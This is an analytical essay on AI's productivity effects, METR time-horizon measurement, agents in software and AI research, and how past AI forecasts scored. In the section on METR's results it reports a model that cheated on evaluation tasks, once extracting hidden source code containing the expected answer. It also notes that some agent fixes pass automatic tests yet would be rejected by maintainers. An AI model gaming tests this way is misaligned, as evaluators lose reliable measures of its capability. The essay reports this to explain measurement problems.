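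The 23 per cent figure has a different weakness, which is that it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one narrow purpose. A general model spreads that cost over many uses. Acemoglu now defends a similar figure on other grounds. Inc. Russia reports that he expects firms to automate about a quarter of the suitable work in ten years, or 5 per cent of all work, judging by how electricity and computers spread. He concedes that models have improved faster than he expected, but says that few products are both easy to adopt and able to change how a firm works. That claim is about how firms use products, so better models don't refute it.

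The share of work hours is better evidence against Acemoglu's productivity estimate. Generative AI already assists 5 to 6 per cent of American work hours, more than the 4.6 per cent of tasks in his formula, with most of his ten-year forecast period remaining. The two figures are only roughly comparable, and many assisted hours may save little time. Acemoglu's 2026 essay is also about work that AI replaces, a much stricter standard than assistance. His forecast about replaced jobs may be right even if his productivity estimate is too low.

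*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways it could matter. One is faster research, since new ideas can raise productivity in tasks that AI never touches. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of what AI saves on existing work at a given level of AI ability. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Brynjolfsson taking the opposite view, that AI has the potential for "massive productivity gains".

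### Frey's verification tax

Frey expects small gains for another reason. He argues that computers sped up calculation and access to information, and people could generally trust the result. A spreadsheet may contain bad data, but its arithmetic is reliable. Generative AI writes the document or code itself and can make convincing mistakes, so someone with expert knowledge still has to check it. Frey calls this the verification tax, and the net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it.

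Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write without AI and 10 minutes with it. If checking the AI's version takes 20 minutes, the writer saves half an hour. If checking means looking up every source again and takes 55 minutes, using AI takes 5 minutes longer. Frey uses checking time to explain the mixed results from studies of workers. Support agents can judge a suggested reply at a glance, while METR's programmers spent much of their time prompting, waiting and correcting. As an example of what happens without checking, he cites Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, which filed a court motion in April 2026 with invented citations that the opposing lawyers found.

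Acemoglu has dictated his writing to speech-recognition software since 1997. He still rereads every email, although a recent version of the software was said to be 99 per cent accurate. If each word independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-word email has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing no mistakes.

The same calculation also suggests the best reply to Frey, which is that the verification tax depends on how reliable AI is. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, 98 per cent of such emails would have no mistakes, and most people would stop rereading them. Firms already skip checks when the risk is low enough. Suppose an AI agent saves $20 of a clerk's time on each payment, and a wrong payment costs $10,000. If the agent gets 1 in 100 wrong, the expected loss is $100 per payment, so someone should check every one. Below 1 error in 500, the expected loss is less than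 the $20 saved, so the firm does better without the checks.

Firms handle human error in much the same way, by testing new staff closely and then checking samples of their work. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) answers Acemoglu's worries about AI systems that misbehave by arguing that people have learned to manage other people, despite their faults, and can learn to manage AI. In Swedish breast screening, for example, hospitals using AI mostly dropped the second reader and still found more cancers.

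Frey's argument is therefore stronger about the next few years than about AI's eventual effect. It can also be defended against the point about sampling. A careless clerk's mistakes are limited to that clerk's work, but a flaw in a widely used model can cause the same mistake in thousands of offices at once, and a sample from one office may miss it. The law and insurers may also keep requiring human checks, as they do in radiology. A partner at a law firm would still be responsible to the judge for every citation, even if the software hardly ever invented one.

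Frey's prediction that AI will not match the computer boom is also less pessimistic than it sounds. That boom left output per hour about 14 per cent higher than it would have been with slower growth. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 per cent gain in total factor productivity would raise output per hour by about 11 per cent in ten years, once capital had caught up (6.8 / 0.6). AI could therefore raise productivity ten times as much as Acemoglu expects and still fall short of the computer boom.

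Frey's longer-term worry is that firms that let AI write first drafts may hire and train fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and so end up with fewer people able to spot its mistakes. Some early evidence suggests that relying on AI gets in the way of learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming tool, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference, and scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. They did worst on the questions about finding errors in code.

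## AI agents in software and AI research

AI agents have advanced furthest in programming, and the companies that build them were among the first to use them heavily. A programmer gives an agent a goal, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the code, makes changes and runs tests until it finishes or stops without succeeding. If AI is underhyped anywhere, the evidence should be strongest here. Agents have improved very quickly on standard benchmarks, and AI now appears to be speeding up its own development. It is much harder to say how much agents have sped up ordinary programmers.

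### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's 50 per cent time horizon has become the standard measure of progress in agents. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the *AI 2027* team called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because ordinary test scores are a poor guide to what a system could do in practice.

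The measurement starts with people. METR hires engineers with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

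p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes people t hours, and β sets how sharply this chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

Suppose an AI attempts ten tasks of each of four lengths, six times each.

| Time the task takes people | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
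| Successes in 60 attempts | 56 | 48 | 30 | 12 |
| Success rate | 93% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Curve with h = 4 hours, β = 1 | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

This AI has a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any other success rate p on the same curve: h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80 per cent the horizon is 4 × 1/4 = 1 hour, and at 99 per cent it is 4/99 of an hour, or less than two and a half minutes.

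The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

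### From two hours to sixteen

In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A year later METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That is nearly a ninefold increase, or a doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months in the long-run trend that Kwa and colleagues found from 2019. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between.

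At the start of September 2026, METR's list of results had no later model. METR tried to add OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the test result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

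| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

### What the horizon leaves out

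The shortage of long tasks is the most immediate problem. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When METR released the current set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and it estimated the length of the others (METR, 2026). If β = 1 and we estimated the horizon from five 16-hour tasks alone, an AI that solved two of them would have a horizon of 16 × 2/3 = 10.7 hours. Solving three would raise the horizon to 24 hours, and solving four would raise it to 64 hours. METR's estimates are steadier because they use all the tasks, but it still calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

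Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises smoothly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but not the growth since GPT-5, which has all been above 30 minutes.

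Marcus's objection to the 50 per cent bar matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute of human work. Under that model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR's curve with β = 1 gives an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 10 minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks. But it finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown in much the same way, so the low bar mostly affects the level of the horizon and not how fast it grows.

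The tasks are also unusually clean, with full instructions and results that a computer can score. METR compares them to work for a new employee or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. An experienced employee would probably finish sooner. Automatic scores can also be too generous. METR's *Notes* describe a study of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix reported faults in open-source software. The study found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' fixes that passed the automatic tests. An agent that scores 80 per cent could therefore produce acceptable work only about 40 per cent of the time.

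If real work were harder for AI by a constant factor, METR's chart would overstate the horizon but get its growth rate right. Naam argues that the gap between the chart and real work is widening. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than the chart does, and the OpenAI figures that fell behind *AI 2027* also fell behind an extrapolation of the chart. Five months at one company is a short record, but Naam's argument is the most serious challenge to extrapolating METR's trend because it concerns the growth rate.

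### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems because its projects come from paying clients and people judge the results. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Judges compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

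In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or 6 projects out of 240. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, or 99 projects, at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Chance would typically move a score near 40 per cent on 240 projects by about three points, so it can't explain a rise of 39 points. Anthropic's table gives about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so about half of the gain came with Claude Fable 5.2.

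The index leaves out work that is physical, needs a team or requires a conversation with the client. Freelancers spend much of their time finding clients, working out what they want and revising the result, whereas the projects in the index come with a usable brief. The index also leaves out the consequences of failure. A client who gave all 240 projects to Fable 5.2 would have to find the 141 that were not good enough, which takes time and sometimes expertise. The index measures capability, so a score of 41.3 per cent does not mean that clients have handed over 41.3 per cent of such projects to AI.

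### Programmers at work

In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced programmers who believed it was speeding them up. The trial's conditions were very different from those of METR's time horizon measurements. The programmers knew their projects well, an advantage that the people METR times on its standard tasks do not have, and agents were still new at the time.

METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but judged the results unreliable. More and more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do even some of their tasks without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse. If AI saved half of all programmers 40 per cent of their time and the others nothing, the average saving would be 20 per cent. If half of the programmers who benefit stayed away, the trial would measure an average saving of only 13 per cent.

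The refusals show that programmers have come to depend on AI, but not that it makes them faster. The programmers in the first trial were also confident that AI had made them faster. METR has since looked for evidence that does not need a control group, such as 5,305 records of its own technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. These records can give only an upper limit on the gain, partly because people ask an agent to do jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

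For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million contributions by about 200,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 per cent of the functions that American programmers contributed, compared with about 12 per cent in China. But programmers who went from no AI use to 30 per cent made only a few per cent more contributions. These data predate Claude Code and similar agents, so the effect could be much larger now.

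Anthropic has handed much more of its coding to AI than the average programmer had by then. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as reported by Winsome Marketing, by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its software, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24.

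Kwa (2026), one of METR's researchers, argued that this implies Anthropic's researchers were producing more than twice as much as they would without coding agents. His colleagues at METR do not all agree. A simple model shows how an eightfold increase in code can become a much smaller increase in research. Suppose that

research output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a)

where a is the share of a researcher's time that went on coding before AI. In this model, researchers keep dividing their time in the same way as coding gets faster, so output grows by a factor of 8^a. If they spent a third of their time coding, output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2), and if they spent half, it rises 2.8-fold. The argument depends on today's code being as concise and useful as the old code, as Kwa acknowledges. An agent that writes three lines where a person would have written one could produce much of the increase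 on its own.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR a much closer look at its progress. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied the company's data on computing, training and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

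In a report published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

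METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, but METR saw signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more.

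Anthropic staff gave a far higher figure. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. A twelvefold gain on some tasks could still be consistent with a doubling overall. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5 of the original time.

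Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The public evidence is therefore mainly the benchmark index.

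METR pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, one could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise stayed at its old rate. Anthropic's estimate in its published assessment of Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included newer internal models.

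METR's finding is still the best evidence of AI's effect on output, since it measures a company's results rather than how fast its staff feel they work. However, it covers only one company, and the output is better AI models, which few other businesses produce. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

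*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI chooses which experiments to run, a part of research that people might be expected to keep for longer. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the AI designed the experiments and drew conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments every time, so better programming could not give an advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each problem among 24 recruited experts.

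AI's efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Three doublings by September 2026 would put the best AI in December 2025 at about 2.3/8, or 29 per cent, of the best expert's efficiency. Eight problems are a small sample, and someone had already decided that they were worth working on. But the results suggest that AI's contribution to research is no longer limited to writing code.

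### Five dates for agents in software

| Arrival date | For AI agents in software |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough | No single event. The time horizon has grown since 2019 and reached about an hour around the start of 2025 |
| First usable product | Claude Code, February 2025 |
| Adoption threshold | Almost certainly passed among programmers in 2025, though AI already wrote about 30% of Americans' new Python functions on GitHub in 2024 |
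| Heavy use | Anthropic by May 2026, when AI wrote over 80% of its new code |
| Measurable effect on output | Anthropic's AI research by October 2026, but not shown for software companies in general |

The last two dates are for Anthropic, which is an unusual company. It went from its first widely available coding agent to a measurable effect on research in about 20 months, compared with nearly 40 years for electricity in American factories. But other software companies may be much further behind, and national productivity figures do not yet show a clear effect in the industries most exposed to AI.

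### Is software a special case?

Software suits AI agents because a computer can easily check much of the work. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, see the error and try again. Developers can also use automatic checks to train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for the successful ones. All the tasks in METR's original test could be checked automatically. A lawyer's advice or a teacher's lesson has no equivalent test, and a firm may not learn for years that its lawyer's advice was bad.

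AI companies were also unusually easy customers to win because they had advantages that a hospital adopting AI lacks. Their staff already understood the tools, they owned the code the agents worked on, and nobody needed a licence to let an agent edit it. When an agent failed, the people who could improve it saw the failure directly.

AI capability has also grown outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends with different absolute horizons, though the data were weaker. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence, because many of its projects have no automatic test and the best score still rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year.

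We can estimate how far other fields are behind software if we assume that their horizons double at the same rate. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. A field whose horizon is a sixteenth of software's is four doublings behind, which is 16 months at a doubling every four months and 28 months at a doubling every seven. A field whose horizon is a thousandth of software's is ten doublings behind, or between three and six years. The assumption is doubtful in fields where nobody can check the work easily enough to train on it.

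Adoption is less likely to follow the same path, because most employers face a slow reorganisation that Anthropic could largely skip. An ordinary software company is a better guide for them than Anthropic. Its programmers have the same agents and can test code as easily, but its customers still have to want the extra software, and its maintainers still have to decide which of the agents' changes to accept.

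## Forecasts of AI scored against what happened

People have predicted the arrival of AI since the 1950s, but few gave probabilities, and most of the recent forecasts are not due until the 2030s or later. The RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of forecasts with known results among the field's main weaknesses. Since mid-2025, enough forecasts have come due to begin scoring them. Mathematics is the clearest case, because AI went from school contests to famous open problems in little more than a year.

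### Five ways to forecast

The simplest method is to extend a trend, as people do with METR's time horizon. It requires no theory of why the trend exists, but it can't show where growth will stop. A trend in benchmark scores also can't continue once the best systems score close to the maximum. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release.

A forecaster can instead argue from similar past cases. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) found that notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that mathematicians settle about half of them within a century. The chance of settling an open conjecture in any given six months is then 1 − 2^(−0.5/100), or about 0.35 per cent. This method works only while the conditions that produced the past cases still hold, and people working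 without AI settled nearly all of those conjectures.

Surveys ask many experts when they expect a milestone and report the median date. Respondents lose nothing by being wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in different ways can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

In forecasting tournaments and question markets, people give probabilities for precisely worded events, and are scored by the organisers or win and lose money as traders. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a list of open mathematical problems and credits AI with a solution only if AI unambiguously supplied the core ideas. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* describes a solution that did not qualify because one of its human authors thought it practically impossible to separate their reasoning from the AI's. Under this rule, a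 forecaster who had correctly predicted that AI would help to solve that problem would have scored badly.

Finally, some people write scenarios, which describe one possible future in detail. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true in full. If a scenario has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 as the most likely year for their main events, but their median estimates were mostly later. Sarma and colleagues recommend using scenarios to decide which futures to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for wars they think unlikely.

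### The Brier score

The usual way to mark a probability is the Brier score:

score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 5 per cent chance and another gave it 40 per cent. The first scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the second (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Lower scores mean smaller errors, so the second forecast was much less wrong, though both forecasters thought the event unlikely.

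A single event can't show that the first forecaster was bad, though. If the true chance was 5 per cent, one such event in twenty will happen anyway. Over many events of this kind, a forecaster who always says 5 per cent averages 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475, while one who always says 40 per cent averages 0.17. More generally, if the true chance is q, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

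which is lowest when p = q. Forecasters therefore get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to this result and to AI's scores on three benchmarks. The table adds the Brier scores.

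| Result | Experts' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

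The benchmark questions were about how high AI would score, so even a good forecaster would not have given the actual result a probability near 100 per cent. If we take each figure as the chance of a result at least that good, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50 per cent over many questions, and the Brier scores would average about 0.33. Both groups did much worse than that. But all four misses came from underestimating how fast language models would improve, so they are not really separate mistakes.

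Superforecasters did better on other subjects. Across the 38 questions with known answers, including some on nuclear weapons and climate technology, they were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The simple rules benefited from questions about slow-moving quantities and about rare events that did not happen, but a forecaster still needs a good reason to depart from a trend.

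The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks therefore doesn't by itself show that they are wrong about AI's long-term risks.

### From contests to open problems

At the start of 2026, AI still seemed a long way from solving important research problems. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who judged in January that AI was at "about the level of a contest problem". An Olympiad problem has a known answer that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, while a research problem may have no answer that anyone can find. Litt's judgement was outdated by May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same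 distance can occur among a set of points.

Larger results followed. In September the same company's AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

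djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wave by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

A forecast from past cases, using a half-life of 100 years, is that mathematicians should settle about 0.35 of 100 open problems in six months. The actual figure was about 90 times as high. The same half-life gives about 21 problems for the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which is consistent with djbinder's count. The method was reasonable for that period but then failed because AI had changed how people solve problems.

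The count covers the problems people talk about most, which AI companies have good reason to attempt. OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 gives a different view because the company reported how many problems it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe the results:

| OpenAI's October release | |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372, or 9% |
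| Full solutions | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Special cases solved | 27% of the 372 |
| Counterexamples | 78, or 21% of the 372 |
| Average computing per result | about 3 hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use |

The model therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of what it tried, which is an extraordinary rate for research problems. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. Four-fifths of the results were not counterexamples, which suggests that AI can do more than search quickly through cases. djbinder reached a similar conclusion. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the problems its model failed to solve. Outsiders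 therefore can't tell which kinds of mathematics are still hard for it.

Counts of solved problems can also mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but the solutions had only just been noticed.

A few people did expect something like this. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who expected AI to sweep through the literature within a few years and solve hundreds or thousands of conjectures, including a few famous ones. Eric Schmidt's prediction in April 2025 that AI mathematicians would match top graduate students within a year was also close. Alberto judged that by the end of 2025 AI was better than students but worse than professors.

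Expert panels expected slower progress. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys repeatedly. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Scored as stated, that forecast gets a fairly good (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. But if an expert had spread the 60 per cent evenly over the 15 years from 2026 to 2040, only 4 per cent would have fallen in 2026, and a 4 per cent forecast scores 0.92. The experts were right that it would probably happen, but they expected it much later than 2026.

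### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Tao posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding.

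They argue that when only people could solve famous problems, a solution was a reliable sign of better understanding, because it nearly always required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof until it was fit for a textbook, and students learned their craft by working on easier problems along the way. An AI company can skip all this, announce the result and move on to the next problem, so a solution no longer shows that anybody understands more than before.

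OpenAI's release partly supports this. It included more than 700 papers, many over 100 pages long, but summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten problems. OpenAI had consulted nine mathematicians about how to publish the results, and promised to pay for conferences where people could study them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his response, one of two in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that the meaning of understanding has changed before. Mathematicians have long relied on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen is right that a long proof can be useful before anyone has digested it.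 But people wrote that proof over decades, and a community of specialists formed around it. That won't happen by itself when hundreds of proofs arrive in one day.

The medallists' objection changes the measure for scoring forecasts from how many problems AI solves to how much mathematicians understand. AI has clearly solved more problems than most forecasters expected, but it is much harder to say whether mathematicians understand more, because nobody has a good way to measure that. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that many mathematicians its reporter met at the field's main congress in July still expected AI to complement their work. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI, told the same reporter that AI would "very shortly" be far better than people at what professional mathematicians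 do now.

### Benchmarks in 2025

One-year forecasts of AI benchmarks have been much more accurate than the 2022 tournament's three-year forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecast in a survey with the best scores at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows the actual gain as a percentage of the gain implied by the median forecast, so 100 per cent means the forecast was exactly right.

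| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

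One of the five forecasts was almost exactly right, one was slightly too low, two were clearly too low and one was too high. On average, AI gained about 19 per cent more than forecasters expected, a small error compared with those of 2022. The shorter horizon made forecasting easier, and forecasters had already seen ChatGPT. The forecast that was clearly too high was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, where AI agents are strongest. To reach the forecast score of 88 per cent, a system would have had to fix most of the hardest faults left in the test.

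### "AI 2027" so far

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its leading AI company is fictional, so any comparison requires a choice of real company.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on the leading company's research | Doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026 | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, most of it because of AI |
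| Length of real research task that AI can do | Fast growth through 2026 | Far slower growth at OpenAI from June to October, on Naam's comparison |
| Leading company's revenue | About $45 billion a year in 2026 | OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune |
| AI better at coding than the best human engineers | March 2027 | Not yet due |

The first row makes the match look closer than it is, because the two measures differ. The scenario compares the pace of research with AI against the pace without it. METR compares Anthropic's progress with the company's own past, and part of that speed-up has other causes. On METR's figures, without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies its pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. That is a little behind the scenario, though METR's range includes values ahead of it.

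Reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but that figure counted sales through partners in full. The lower figure, which doesn't, is still above the scenario's. The scenario's financial forecasts, which people thought wildly optimistic in April 2025, have therefore come true roughly on time, while growth in task length, a measure of capability, has fallen behind.

Most of the scenario's dramatic events are still ahead. Early in 2027 its fictional company triples the pace of its research, and by March it has AI programmers better than any person. The scenario will be much easier to test by next summer.

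### Surveys whose dates moved

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will outperform people at every task, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later, according to Sarma and colleagues. In the same period, the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

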